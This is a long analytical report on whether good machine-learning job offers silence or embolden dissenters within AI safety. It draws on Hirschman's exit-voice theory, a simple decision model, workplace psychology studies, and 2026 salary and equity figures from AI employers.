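# How the machine-learning job market affects dissent within AI safety

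## Hirschman's claim that easy exit weakens protest, and the field it is applied to

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at stopping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, with human extinction as the worst case. People usually enter the field because they think the danger is large. Some later decide that it is smaller than their colleagues believe. Many of these people, especially those who can train and test large AI models, could earn more in jobs unrelated to safety. If a safety researcher concludes that the field exaggerates the danger and then takes a much better offer from a company that wants the same skills, others may never hear the argument.

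The answer matters outside the field because governments, journalists and donors treat safety researchers' views as expert opinion. If sceptics tend to leave quietly, the people who remain will agree with each other more than the evidence warrants, and a survey of them will show a consensus that the job market helped create. The theory behind this worry comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's short 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which deals with railways, schools, shops and political parties.

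### Exit and voice

Hirschman starts from an organisation in decline, such as a firm whose product gets worse, a union with poor leaders, or a badly governed state. Its customers or members can leave, which he calls exit, or try to change the organisation, which he calls voice. Voice ranges from faint grumbling to violent protest. Loyalty is the attachment that makes a person put off leaving and try voice first.

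Economists of Hirschman's day knew a lot about exit but said little about voice. His favourite example was Milton Friedman, who wanted parents to express their views of a school by withdrawing their children, and who found political channels cumbersome by comparison. Hirschman replied that someone with less training in economics might suppose that the direct way to express a view is to express it. Voice is more informative than exit. A manager who loses customers learns that something is wrong but has to guess what, whereas a complaint includes a reason the manager can check.

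Hirschman's doubts about exit went back to the Nigerian railways, which he had looked at in the 1960s while studying development projects. The railways ran badly, and trucks were taking their freight even on routes that should have strongly favored rail, such as the 800 or so miles that peanuts traveled to the ports. Contrary to the textbook view, this competition did not make the railways improve. Lost business hardly hurt the managers, because they could count on the national treasury to cover the deficit. The shippers most likely to make trouble for them had also switched to trucks, so nobody with much force pressed for reform. Without trucks, those shippers would have had to fight for better trains.

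Hirschman sees the same pattern in public schools, and he also explains who leaves first. When a seller raises the price, the first buyers to leave are those who barely thought the product worth buying. When quality falls and a better but more expensive substitute exists, the most demanding buyers leave first. The parents who care most about education suffer most from a public school's decline and are the most willing to pay for a private one, so they leave early. The public school loses a few pupils, which may not alarm anyone, but it also loses the parents who would have filled the meetings and pressed the board. Hirschman concluded that for goods like this, a tight monopoly can be better than partial competition, because the most demanding customers have to stay with everyone else.

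Managers who want to avoid conflict may be glad to see their loudest critics leave. Hirschman noted that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, and he suggested that the region's generous practice of asylum almost amounted to a "conspiracy in restraint of voice". A research director who finds a sceptic tiresome might feel similar relief when another company makes the sceptic an offer.

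### The see-saw

In the simplest version of the relation, which Hirschman gives in the book's third chapter, voice is what remains after exit. Only customers who haven't left are around to complain, so the fewer the ways out, the more management depends on complaints to learn that something is wrong. Hirschman adds that some customers who could leave stay for a while because they think they might change things. They are passing up a certain improvement elsewhere for an uncertain one here, so the better the alternative, the more confident they have to be before staying makes sense.

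Easy exit can also weaken protest more slowly. Arguing well inside an organisation, unlike leaving it, takes practice, allies, and some knowledge of who listens to whom, and people who can always leave have little reason to acquire any of these. Hirschman writes on page 43 that available exit can "atrophy the development of the art of voice". If he is right, an organisation with easy exit loses the complaints of the people who leave, and the people who stay are also worse at complaining.

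Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, turned the see-saw into a small game. Members and leaders of an organisation divide something of size 1. If the members leave, they get *q*<sub>C</sub> and the leaders get *q*<sub>L</sub>, and the two add up to less than 1, so a break-up wastes something. Before any of this the members can pay a cost *w* to organise, which is Gehlbach's version of voice. Organised members bargain and split the gain from staying together equally with the leaders, which gives them (1 + *q*<sub>C</sub> − *q*<sub>L</sub>)/2. Unorganised members get a take-it-or-leave-it offer worth exactly *q*<sub>C</sub>, just enough to keep them. Organising therefore pays only when

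*w* < (1 − *q*<sub>C</sub> − *q*<sub>L</sub>)/2.

The right-hand side shrinks as *q*<sub>C</sub> grows. Suppose the leaders would get 0.2 from a break-up and organising costs 0.2. Members who could get 0.2 elsewhere receive 0.5 if they organise and 0.2 if they don't, a gain of 0.3, which covers the cost. If they could get 0.6 elsewhere, they receive 0.7 if they organise and 0.6 if they don't. The gain is then 0.1, which is less than the cost, so they keep quiet.

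In a labour market, *q*<sub>C</sub> corresponds to a person's outside option, the best other job they could realistically get. Hirschman expected better outside options to produce more exit and less voice, which this report calls the silencing prediction. Gehlbach's algebra also gives some support to the opposite view, since members who have already organised do better (0.7 instead of 0.5) when their alternatives improve. This result is the basis for the leverage prediction, that good job offers make people bolder and more persuasive.

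Hirschman's claim that easy exit weakens protest has weaker support than its fame suggests. Gehlbach cites a 2000 review of three decades of research, in which Keith Dowding and colleagues were disappointed by the empirical support for Hirschman's arguments. The political theorist Brian Barry had made a more basic objection in 1974. Hirschman writes as if people choose between leaving and speaking, but they decide separately whether to leave and whether to speak, so a person can resign with an open letter or stay for twenty years without saying anything.

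Barry's point means that to show an easy exit silenced somebody, one must show both that they left without speaking and that they were likely to have spoken if they had stayed. Hirschman's own life includes an extreme case where the second condition fails. Heins (2020), in *Can refugee speak*, quotes him on the young Jews who, like himself, emigrated from Germany after Hitler took power and left a weakened community behind. He suspected that a "carefully repressed sense of guilt" about this was the true origin of the book. But he also thought that effective voice was by then impossible for both those who left and those who stayed, so exit had not reduced it.

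### The field and its risk estimates

Companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ safety researchers alongside many more people who do capabilities work, which is research and engineering to make AI systems more powerful. Other safety researchers work at nonprofits such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do without human help, and Redwood Research, which designs safeguards against models that might deceive their developers. Such nonprofits depend heavily on donations, and much of the money comes from a few philanthropic funders. Universities produce a good part of the technical research and most of the philosophy. Some governments have also hired technical staff. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities.

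Machine-learning researchers can move easily between safety and capabilities work. An engineer who builds tests for deceptive behaviour uses much the same skills, and often the same software, as one who makes a model better at programming. Staff who write policy papers, or philosophers who ask whether an advanced AI would seek power, have less obvious alternatives outside AI safety.

A risk estimate, often called "p(doom)" in conversation, is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It is a judgement, since there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. It also depends on the wording of the question, including the date by which the catastrophe must happen, whether a permanent loss of human control counts if everybody survives, and whether the answer should assume that someone builds AI far beyond human ability or include the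 chance that nobody does. Two people who give different numbers may therefore disagree about the world or may have answered different questions. Even allowing for that, the spread is very wide, with well-informed people publicly giving figures from well under 1% to above 90%.

Because disagreement about risk is ordinary in AI safety, "dissenter" has to mean more than someone whose estimate differs from a colleague's. A lower-estimate dissenter is someone working in or close to AI safety whose risk estimate is well below that of most colleagues. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% is a dissenter in an office where most people say 20%, but would seem alarmist at many software firms. Such a person may still think the work is worthwhile, since a 2% chance of catastrophe could justify a great deal of effort. Higher-estimate dissenters think their employer or the field understates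 the danger.

### Leaving an employer, leaving safety work, leaving the debate

When the Nigerian shipper in Hirschman's example started sending peanuts by truck, the exit was complete, because the shipper stopped being a railway customer and stopped caring about the trains. For a safety researcher, "exit" can mean several things, which need not happen together.

A sceptical researcher can leave an employer without leaving the field, for example by moving from a nonprofit to a university group that works on the same problems. The nonprofit no longer has the sceptic in its meetings, but the field may have lost nothing, and it may have gained if the new job leaves more time for writing.

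People can leave safety work without leaving their employer. An engineer at an AI company can transfer from the safety team to the team that trains the next model. The engineer will probably stop reviewing safety papers and attending safety workshops, and surveys that sample people by the work they do will no longer include them.

People leave the public debate about AI risk when they stop publishing, posting and answering questions about it. They can do this without changing jobs. They can also change both employer and line of work and keep arguing in public for years, in which case the prediction that they would fall silent was wrong.

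Hirschman's theory gives most reason to worry about silent exit, meaning leaving without having stated the disagreement in any form that colleagues or the public could answer. A frank memo to the head of research in the last week of a job counts as stating it, even if no outsider ever sees the memo, but a vague farewell message about new challenges does not. Silent exits are hard to count from outside because the public record looks the same whether someone argued privately and failed or never argued.

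### Where the comparison strains

Hirschman's customers react to a decline, such as trains running later than they used to, that everyone agrees is bad, including the railway's managers. A dissenter who thinks the danger from AI is lower than colleagues estimate reacts to a belief that seems mistaken. The organisation may be doing its job as well as ever, and perhaps only the dissenter has changed. The dissenter may also be wrong. It is therefore harder to describe what is lost when the dissenter leaves without protest than when a railway's customer does. If the dissenter has a good argument, colleagues go on overrating the danger. If the argument is bad, they miss the chance to find out why it fails, which is worth something but much less.

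Bargaining fits poorly for a related reason. In Gehlbach's model, leaders can keep members content by giving them a larger share. An employer can meet a demand for higher pay this way, but a raise can't resolve a disagreement about how likely something is, though it may persuade the dissenter to stay and drop the subject.

The order of departure may also differ. In Hirschman's schools, the parents who care most about quality leave first. In AI safety, lowering one's estimate of the risk weakens one of the main reasons for working in the field. A researcher who accepted a lower salary because the work seemed desperately urgent, and who now finds it merely useful, has less reason to keep accepting it. So the people most inclined to leave could be those whose estimates have fallen furthest, even if they never cared more than anyone else about the quality of the field's reasoning. For someone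 worried about a lopsided consensus, this is worse than the pattern in the schools, because the same change of view that leads researchers to disagree also gives them a reason to leave.

Hirschman argued in 1970 that exit ends the chance of voice, whereas a person who tries voice first can still leave afterwards. That is roughly true of a shipper or a parent. But a former safety researcher can still write a paper or a blog post, and may do so more freely without a manager to please, provided the new employer and any agreement with the old one allow it. The researcher may no longer have much reason to write, however, because the audience consists of former colleagues, the subject is no longer part of the job, and spare time is limited.

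In a later essay, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman conceded that he had underrated voice by treating exit as generally costless, loyalty aside, and voice as typically costly in time, effort and perhaps money. He now thought that the cost of voice sometimes turns into a benefit. This plausibly happens in research. Unlike a complaint about freight trains, a well-argued paper against the prevailing view can make a researcher's name, and many people in AI safety enjoy arguing. The assumption that exit is free also needs checking, since people who leave may lose friends and a sense of purpose as well as a job.

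### East Germany, where exit and voice grew together

Hirschman himself made the largest revision to his theory in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993), after private flight and public protest together brought down the communist regime in East Germany. Until then, people had mostly experienced the two as alternatives. The idea that exit weakens protest was also a natural way to read East German history, since discontented citizens who left for West Germany were no longer there to make trouble.

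In 1989 Hungary opened its border to the West and East Germans left through it in large numbers, but protest at home did not subside. Lohmann, a political scientist, records demonstrations on thirteen consecutive Mondays between 25 September and 18 December, with a peak turnout of more than 300,000 on 6 November. The Berlin Wall fell a few days later, and within a year East Germany had ceased to exist. Detlef Pollack, a sociologist at the University of Leipzig who evidently saw the events there at close range, pointed out that they contradicted Hirschman's model in so far as it treated exit and voice as rivals. Hirschman called Pollack's articles the most stimulating contributions to the discussion.

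Some demonstrators chanted "we want out". Others chanted "we're staying here", which activists in Leipzig later told Hirschman meant either that they would stay although they didn't like it, or that the authorities wouldn't get rid of them. Hirschman cites a newspaper report from September 1989 in which would-be leavers and stayers marched separately. The blog essay *We want out/We're staying put* (2021) says the two slogans often came from the same dissenters, which is doubtful as a general description given that report. Exit and voice can grow together across a population although few individuals do both, because one person's departure moves another to speak.

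Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, argues that mass exit strengthened protest by giving protesters a focal point that everyone could see and gather around. *We want out/We're staying put* offers a more personal mechanism, in which people take greater risks in confronting a regime when they know they can still escape. This fallback mechanism carries over to employment fairly easily, where it amounts to the leverage prediction. The focal point is harder to transfer. East Germans left in crowds, in front of television cameras, and few people watching can have doubted what they thought of their government. Machine-learning researchers leave one at a time, in a field where changing jobs is routine, and the colleagues who stay often can't tell whether someone left because they estimated the risk to be lower or because the new job paid more.

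## What good job offers should do to dissent, and what workplace studies found

Gehlbach's game models a group bargaining with its leaders, but a safety researcher who has come to doubt the field's risk estimates is more often alone. A model of one person's decision fits this case better and helps determine when the silencing prediction should hold and when the leverage prediction should.

### One dissenter's choice

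The dissenter can stay in the job and keep quiet, stay and argue, or leave for the best job available elsewhere. Suppose the present job is worth *u* to this person, counting pay, friends and the sense of doing something useful, and the outside job is worth *w*. Switching jobs subtracts *k* from what the dissenter gains, and arguing subtracts *c*. Arguing has a probability *q* of persuading the decision-makers, which would be worth *B*.

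| Choice | Value to the dissenter |
|---|---|
| Stay silent | *u* |
| Stay and argue | *u* + *qB* − *c* |
| Leave | *w* − *k* |

The dissenter takes whichever is worth most. The cost of arguing is

*c* = *c*<sub>0</sub> + *d* × max(0, *u* − (*w* − *k*)).

Here *c*<sub>0</sub> is the time and awkwardness that any argument involves, and *d* is the chance that the dissenter loses the job for speaking up. The net loss from leaving is *u* − (*w* − *k*), which is everything the person would lose by moving, minus what the outside job would add. If it is negative, the person has nothing to fear from dismissal, and the "max" sets the term for the risk of dismissal to zero.

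In the model, a better outside job has two effects. It raises the value of leaving, which is the silencing prediction. It also makes losing the present job hurt less, so arguing becomes safer, which is the leverage prediction. Each extra unit of *w* adds a full unit to the value of leaving but at most *d* units to the value of arguing. Since *d* is a probability, leaving normally becomes more attractive relative to arguing as offers improve.

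As long as *qB* is larger than *c*<sub>0</sub>, the dissenter argues when

*u* − (*qB* − *c*<sub>0</sub>)/*d* < *w* − *k* < *u* + (*qB* − *c*<sub>0</sub>).

Dissenters whose outside offers fall below the lower limit keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs, while those whose offers exceed the upper limit leave. Someone whose offers improved steadily from very bad to very good would therefore keep quiet at first, then argue, then leave. So both predictions can be right, but about people whose offers differ in quality.

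### An example with invented numbers

Suppose *q* is 0.1, *B* is 300, *c*<sub>0</sub> is 5 and *d* is 0.4. These numbers, and the ones in the table, are invented. It may help to think of the amounts as thousands of dollars a year, with friendship and purpose given a dollar value.

| Person | *u* | *w* | *k* | Stay silent | Stay and argue | Leave | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 200 | 500 | 50 | 200 | 225 | 450 | Leaves |
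| Engineer attached to the work | 500 | 500 | 50 | 500 | 505 | 450 | Argues |
| Philosopher | 110 | 90 | 30 | 110 | 115 | 60 | Argues |
| Philosopher, with *d* = 0.6 | 110 | 90 | 30 | 110 | 105 | 60 | Stays silent |

The engineer in the top row would lose nothing by being dismissed, and arguing is worth 25 more than keeping quiet. But the outside job is worth much more than either, so the engineer leaves. The engineer would stay and argue only if the outside job were worth less than 275 or the chance of persuading colleagues were above 85%.

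Attachment to the work narrowly changes the outcome. If the engineer values the present job at 500, out of loyalty to the team or a belief that the work matters, arguing is the best choice by a margin of 5. At 520, the engineer goes quiet because there is too much to lose. An employer who makes a job very pleasant keeps its critics but also gives them a reason to be careful about what they say.

The philosopher, who has a poor outside option, argues when the chance of losing the job is 40% but stays silent when it is 60%. If the outside job were slightly better, with a *w* of 100 instead of 90, the philosopher would argue even at 60%. A better offer can therefore lead a philosopher to speak up and an engineer to leave.

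The example gives everyone the same *B*, which is probably too high for people with low risk estimates. A researcher who thinks colleagues understate the danger may believe that persuading them could save many lives. A dissenter with a lower estimate usually expects smaller benefits, such as less wasted effort and better-spent donations. If *B* is 40 instead of 300, then *qB* is 4, which is less than the fixed cost of 5. This person stays silent at any wage, and would leave for a better job without speaking up. With these numbers, the same holds for any *B* below 50.

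That makes the silencing prediction hard to test, because a well-paid sceptic who says nothing may be quiet only because there seemed little to gain from speaking. Some sceptics do have a large *B*, perhaps because they think exaggerated fears lead to bad laws, or because they hate to see people accept a weak argument.

The model also leaves out the option of both leaving and arguing, which Brian Barry insisted on. Someone who has left no longer risks the old job, but former colleagues may listen less closely. Suppose the departed engineer's chance of persuading them falls by half, to 0.05, and the fixed cost stays at 5. Arguing from outside then adds 15, which exceeds that cost, so the engineer leaves and argues. Whether a good offer silences anyone therefore depends on how *q* and *c* change after the move, and a new employer that dislikes public controversy could raise *c* a good deal.

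### Scarce skills as bargaining power

The model treats *q* as fixed, but managers may listen more closely to someone they can't replace. Better outside offers would then make a dissenter more persuasive as well as safer. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, made roughly this case for AI workers. Belfield reviewed their campaigns between 2013 and 2019 and attributed the successes to a coherent shared culture and to bargaining power, which came from high demand for scarce workers. At the time, specialists with little or no industry experience could make $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. A company that depends on such people can't wait out a dispute with a skeleton crew.

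The best-known of these campaigns took place at Google, whose part in Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme to analyse drone footage with AI, became public in March 2018. Some 3,000 employees signed an open letter against Google's involvement in April, and in June the company announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield opens the paper with an employer making the leverage prediction. In 2019 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told researchers to vote with their feet and added that "researchers individually have a lot of power".

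Belfield also lists things that weaken the workers' bargaining power. Few people in technology companies belong to a union. Many have signed non-disclosure agreements, which can limit what they say in public even after they leave. The supply of trained people was growing, and unless demand grew as fast, each worker would become easier to replace.

It's hard to say how much of the Google result came from the workers' scarce skills. Google sells to the public and has to care about its image, which Belfield counts as a separate advantage for the workers. Thousands of signatures would also worry most managers, whatever the signatories could earn elsewhere. Belfield also cites a small survey of British technology workers in which 16% of those in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers generally. These figures don't show how many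 of those who left had argued first.

Lower-estimate dissenters face a bigger problem. Belfield's campaigners had scarce skills, a shared culture, and large numbers. A lower-estimate dissenter disagrees with most colleagues by definition, so even an engineer whom every company wants to hire has only the bargaining power that comes from scarce skills.

More recent evidence on AI workers' activism is thin. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, reports that big AI companies seem to be taking on more military work with less resistance from their staff, but claims only "some evidence" for this, which comes from outside the academic literature. If this is right, scarce skills were not enough to keep the protests going. The objectors might have left, changed their minds, or decided that protest no longer worked, and these explanations have quite different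 implications for Hirschman's theory. Reis also suggests that scholars of collective action have paid these workers little attention because people assume that skilled, mobile workers have little incentive to resist, whereas Belfield draws the opposite conclusion from their mobility.

### Three studies by Rusbult and colleagues

Psychologists tested the effect of outside options more directly in *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues, 1988). They sorted reactions to problems at work into four kinds. Exit includes both quitting and thinking about quitting. Voice is actively trying to improve things, from talking to a supervisor to whistle-blowing. Loyalty, in their sense, is waiting patiently for things to get better, and neglect is letting one's work slip by turning up late or putting in less effort. They expected good alternatives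 to encourage both exit and voice, reasoning that a person who could leave has a motive to act and some power to get results.

Rusbult and colleagues began with 128 psychology students at the University of Kentucky, who each read a story about an office worker. The worker's supervisor let the worker organise a report freely, but then the office manager asked for a long list of unwelcome changes. In some versions the worker had a very attractive job offer from another company, and in others a poor one. They also varied how much the worker had liked the job before and whether the worker had been there two months or two years. The students rated from 1 to 9 how likely they would be to react in various ways.

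With the good offer, the average rating for exit rose from 2.44 to 5.65, and the average for voice rose from 6.21 to 6.75. Both increases were predicted, but exit rose about six times as much. The voice questions also covered fairly tame actions: going to the supervisor or the office manager, asking co-workers for advice, and suggesting changes to how the office supervised work. Students who rated one of these highly often didn't rate another highly, and the scale's reliability was only 0.45 out of a possible 1.

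The next study was a postal survey of real employees, members of the Communication Workers of America at a large telephone company. Of the 864 people sent the questionnaire, 473 answered. They rated their chances of finding a job as good as their current one, and how far various statements about exit and voice applied to them. Rusbult and colleagues then estimated the effect of good alternatives while holding constant satisfaction and investment, their term for what a person has put into a job and would lose by leaving, such as seniority, friends at work and training that is no use elsewhere. The regression coefficient was 0.276 for voice and 0.228 for exit.

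This is the paper's best evidence for the leverage prediction, since voice rose at least as much as exit and the respondents had real jobs. People who reported more exit also tended to report more voice, with a correlation of 0.21, so one doesn't appear to fall as the other rises. But the survey measured everything at the same time, and confident people may both rate their job prospects highly and speak up a lot, without either causing the other. Satisfaction, investment and alternatives together also explained only about 8% of the differences in voice, compared with a third of the differences in exit.

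In the last study, 80 students spent two hours in a mock newsroom, decoding reports written in shorthand. After each session a supervisor gave them a written evaluation, each one harsher than the last. The students knew that another task would become available after three sessions. It paid about $4.35 on average for half of them and about $2.90 for the rest. They filled in questionnaires after every session, and good alternatives again raised both scores, exit from 2.86 to 4.18 and voice from 3.81 to 4.08 on a seven-point scale. Rusbult and colleagues count the small rise in voice as an effect, although its test statistic (*F* = 3.07) would pass the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test.

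At the end, each student had to pick one of four memos to send to the supervisor.

| Memo | Poor alternative (40 students) | Good alternative (40 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Exit: transfer me to the other task | 8 | 16 |
| Voice: I'll stay, but you should make changes | 12 | 11 |
| Loyalty: I'm sticking with this task | 7 | 6 |
| Neglect: I'll carry on, with less enthusiasm | 13 | 7 |

Exits doubled, while voice hardly changed. Rusbult and colleagues read this as support for their theory, but they counted exit and voice together as "active" responses. That total rose from 20 to 27, and all of the increase came from exit.

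The memos don't support Hirschman much either. If good alternatives drew away people who would otherwise have complained, the voice row should have shrunk, but it lost only one student, while the neglect row lost six. This suggests that most of the extra leavers would otherwise have stayed and neglected their work. The groups are small, though, so the comparison could easily have missed a true difference in voice of 15 percentage points in either direction.

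The other factors that Rusbult and colleagues varied also seem to matter for voice. Among students whose present task paid well, 14 chose the voice memo and 9 the exit memo, compared with 9 and 15 among those whose task paid badly. In all three studies, people who had invested more in the job tended to use voice more, mainly if they were satisfied with it, though in the telephone-company survey the difference between the satisfied and the dissatisfied was too small to rule out chance. These results resemble the case of the engineer who stays and argues out of attachment to the work.

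### Why the ratings and the memos disagree

On a questionnaire, people can rate every option highly. A student with a good alternative can honestly say that quitting has become much more appealing and complaining a bit more appealing. The memo requires the student to choose between them, so the result depends only on which option the student prefers.

The decision model produces the same pattern. Each one-unit rise in *w* raises the value of arguing by *d* and the value of leaving by one unit. A dissenter who rates the options separately will therefore rate both higher, with the larger increase for leaving, as in the office story and the newsroom. But if the dissenter has to choose between them, they may well leave, even though arguing looks better than it did before.

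The wording of the memos also biased the result, because no memo let students tell the supervisor what was wrong and then leave. The voice memo began with a wish to keep working on the task, and the exit memo contained no complaint, only a request to transfer after weighing up the alternatives. In effect, the design was based on the assumption that people choose between leaving and speaking, which Barry denied.

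Each measure suits a different situation. The ratings are a fair guide to someone at an AI company who has good prospects but no particular offer to answer this month, because that person can act on both impulses. The forced choice is closer to the situation of someone who has an offer with a deadline. However, Rusbult and colleagues acknowledge that none of their studies measured actual behaviour. Even the memos had no consequences beyond a two-hour session that paid $5.

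### Civil servants, managers and harassment complaints

An earlier study also gives the leverage prediction some support. *When Bureaucrats Get the Blues* (Rusbult and Lowery, 1985) used a 1979 attitude survey of US federal employees and found that those with better job alternatives showed more exit, more voice and less neglect. They also showed more loyalty, which nobody had predicted. This is odd, because loyalty here means waiting patiently, and these employees had somewhere else to go. Perhaps capable, well-regarded employees both rate their prospects highly and behave better in every way the survey measured. If so, that could also explain part of the link between job alternatives and voice.

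Turnley and Feldman (1999), in *The Impact of Psychological Contract Violations on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect*, studied more than 800 managers. A psychological contract is what an employee believes the employer has promised, written or not. Managers who thought their employer had broken these promises reported more exit, more voice and more neglect. Circumstances such as attractive jobs elsewhere changed how strongly a broken promise led to exit, but not how strongly it led to voice. This matches the newsroom memos, where outside options affected who left but had no visible effect on who complained.

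All of these studies rely on what people said about themselves or did in a laboratory. *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2022) uses evidence from real complaints. In anonymous surveys, at least 1 in 28 American workers report sexual harassment at work in a given year, but only 1 in 11,000 file a formal charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces anti-discrimination law. Dahl and Knepper suspected that fear of being fired keeps victims quiet, and that the fear is worse when other jobs are scarce.

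The researchers couldn't count complaints that people never made, so they looked at the quality of the complaints people did make. If victims become more afraid, they should report only the most serious or clear-cut cases, and the agency should find merit in a larger share of charges. That share did rise when outside options got worse. Each extra percentage point of unemployment in a state and industry raised the probability that a charge had merit by 0.5 to 0.7%. After North Carolina cut its maximum unemployment benefit from $535 to $350 a week and shortened how long people could claim it, the share of charges with merit rose by 7 percentage points, an increase of more than 30% relative to comparison states.

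The inference holds only if harassment doesn't become more severe when workers have fewer alternatives, except through their greater reluctance to complain. If so, this is the strongest evidence for the safety half of the leverage prediction, because it concerns real complaints and the benefit cut was unrelated to how outspoken workers were. In the model's terms, a lower *w* made leaving a worse option and pushed people below the lower limit, where they stay silent. The study is less helpful on the upper limit, because unemployment benefit makes dismissal less frightening but is hardly a tempting alternative to a job. It therefore can't show what happens when the outside option is far better than the current job.

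### From complaints about work to disputes about beliefs

In nearly all of this research, the employer could fix the problem, for example by having an office manager stop interfering or by keeping the company's promises. No employer can settle a disagreement about risk that way, though an employee with a rival offer might get permission to publish a sceptical paper or a transfer to a project that makes more sense to a sceptic. A rival offer from a capabilities team might even make the sceptic's argument less persuasive, because colleagues may suspect that the sceptic has talked themselves into a convenient opinion. A rival offer might also make the argument more persuasive, since people tend to listen to those whom other employers want. None of these studies tested either possibility.

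The idea that outside options make speaking safer should carry over better. Retaliation is probably milder for an unpopular opinion than for a harassment complaint, and may amount to a dull assignment or a lukewarm reference. Still, a person who could easily find other work has less reason to fear it. How much this matters depends on *d*. Where people enjoy internal argument, *d* could be close to zero, and better offers would then do almost nothing for voice.

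Voice in these studies was also easier than making a serious case that one's colleagues overestimate the danger from AI. In the newsroom questionnaire, it even included a promise to work harder. Making that case can take weeks of reading and writing, often outside working hours, and invites replies from people who have thought about little else for years. In the invented example, raising the fixed cost of arguing from 5 to 30 stops everyone in the table from arguing.

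The dispute can also change how much the job is worth. Rusbult and colleagues treated people's satisfaction before a problem arose as separate from the problem, and found that satisfied people were more inclined to speak up. For a safety researcher, satisfaction and the dispute are harder to separate, because a lower risk estimate also lowers *u*, which makes the researcher more likely to leave even if the outside offer stays the same.

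Finally, the stakes in the experiments were tiny. In the newsroom, the better alternative paid $1.45 more than the poor one. A machine-learning engineer may be able to multiply an already comfortable salary, and in the model an offer that large is well above what it takes for most people to leave rather than stay and argue. Neither the newsroom memos nor the surveys measured whether people speak up as they leave or afterwards.

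## Working out what leaving costs a machine-learning researcher

The engineer in the invented example left without arguing because the outside job was worth two and a half times as much as the current one. Job advertisements from 2026 suggest a much smaller salary gap between safety nonprofits and AI companies, at least in California. But the companies also give their staff equity, meaning shares or options to buy shares at a fixed price, which can be worth far more than the salary. In the decision model, the net loss from leaving also depends on friends, standing, visas and contract terms.

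### Advertised salaries

Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026), an advertisement for safety researchers in San Francisco, offers a salary of $350,000 to $500,000 plus equity. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, offers salaries nearly as high. METR (2026) offered an infrastructure engineer with at least eight years' experience about $286,000 to $429,000. For researchers, it listed $250,000 to $450,000 and was open to paying exceptional people much more. Another copy of the researcher advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff*, gives a higher range of $286,000 to $503,000. As a nonprofit, METR has no shares to offer, and a general notice to applicants from 2023 describes its pay as competitive with Bay Area technology jobs "excluding equity".

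A researcher in the middle of METR's lower range who moved to the middle of Anthropic's would gain $75,000 in salary, and one near the top might gain very little. In 2024 METR advertised research scientist jobs at $158,000 to $365,000, and the bottom of the range has since risen by more than half. Smaller and less well-known safety nonprofits may not be able to raise pay like this.

The gap is much wider in Britain. In the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advertisement, which closed in September 2026, most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. The institute also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, which adds roughly £21,600 at the top of the scale, where only about half of the pay counts as base. Anthropic advertised a research job at £250,000 to £270,000 plus equity. Even the institute's best-paid researchers would therefore gain more than £80,000 a year by moving there,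 before equity.

Academic jobs pay even less. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, advertised a permanent research post at £96,000 to £115,000. In June 2026 it advertised a two-year post at £45,505 to £51,465, about what a London university pays someone a few years past a doctorate. But academics can usually choose their own questions and publish unpopular answers, which should appeal to a sceptic.

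Researchers who leave also lose access to computing power and the newest models. The AI Security Institute promises its researchers ample computing and access to several leading models before release, and few university groups could match either. This matters little to a sceptic who thinks the usual arguments for expecting catastrophe contain a logical mistake. But a sceptic whose case depends on experiments with the latest models would find it harder to persuade anyone while working at a university.

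| Employer | Job | Advertised salary | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, San Francisco | Safety researcher | $350,000–$500,000 | Yes |
| METR, Berkeley | Researcher | $250,000–$450,000 | No |
| Anthropic, pay in pounds | Researcher | £250,000–£270,000 | Yes |
| AI Security Institute, London | Researcher | £65,000–£145,000 | No |
| Alan Turing Institute, London | Permanent researcher | £96,000–£115,000 | No |
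| Alan Turing Institute, London | Two-year post | £45,505–£51,465 | No |

These pay figures apply only to people who get the job, and many people at nonprofits or government institutes would not get an offer from Anthropic.

A few famous offers are far higher than typical pay in the market. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The job board Fast AI Jobs, in its copy of Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), gives a median of $300,000 and a maximum of $500,000 for 89 research-engineer salaries. These figures leave out equity and cover only employers that disclose their pay, so they probably understate what the best-known companies pay. Even so, a funder who assumes that every sceptical engineer is turning down $100 million will greatly overestimate what the market offers most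 of them.

### What the shares are worth, and to whom

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), the employee equity pool consisted of options on 1.77 billion shares and 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which become shares once an employee has stayed long enough. At that price, the pool comes to about $232.5 billion, or an average of $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees.

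Few Anthropic employees hold close to the average of over $40 million. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites a Hill.com estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and that 600 early employees hold more than $100 million. If that is right, the typical employee has around $10 million or less, under a quarter of the average. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) cites a lower count of at least 400 people with more than $100 million. Both counts are outside estimates, and neither separates safety researchers from other employees.

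The average is an even worse guide to what Anthropic would offer a new recruit. Cameron reports that employees' options let them buy shares at an average price of $2.91. Someone who joins now will presumably get shares at close to their current market value, which could rise or fall. A METR researcher weighing an offer from Anthropic should ask how many shares it includes and disregard the $43.9 million figure.

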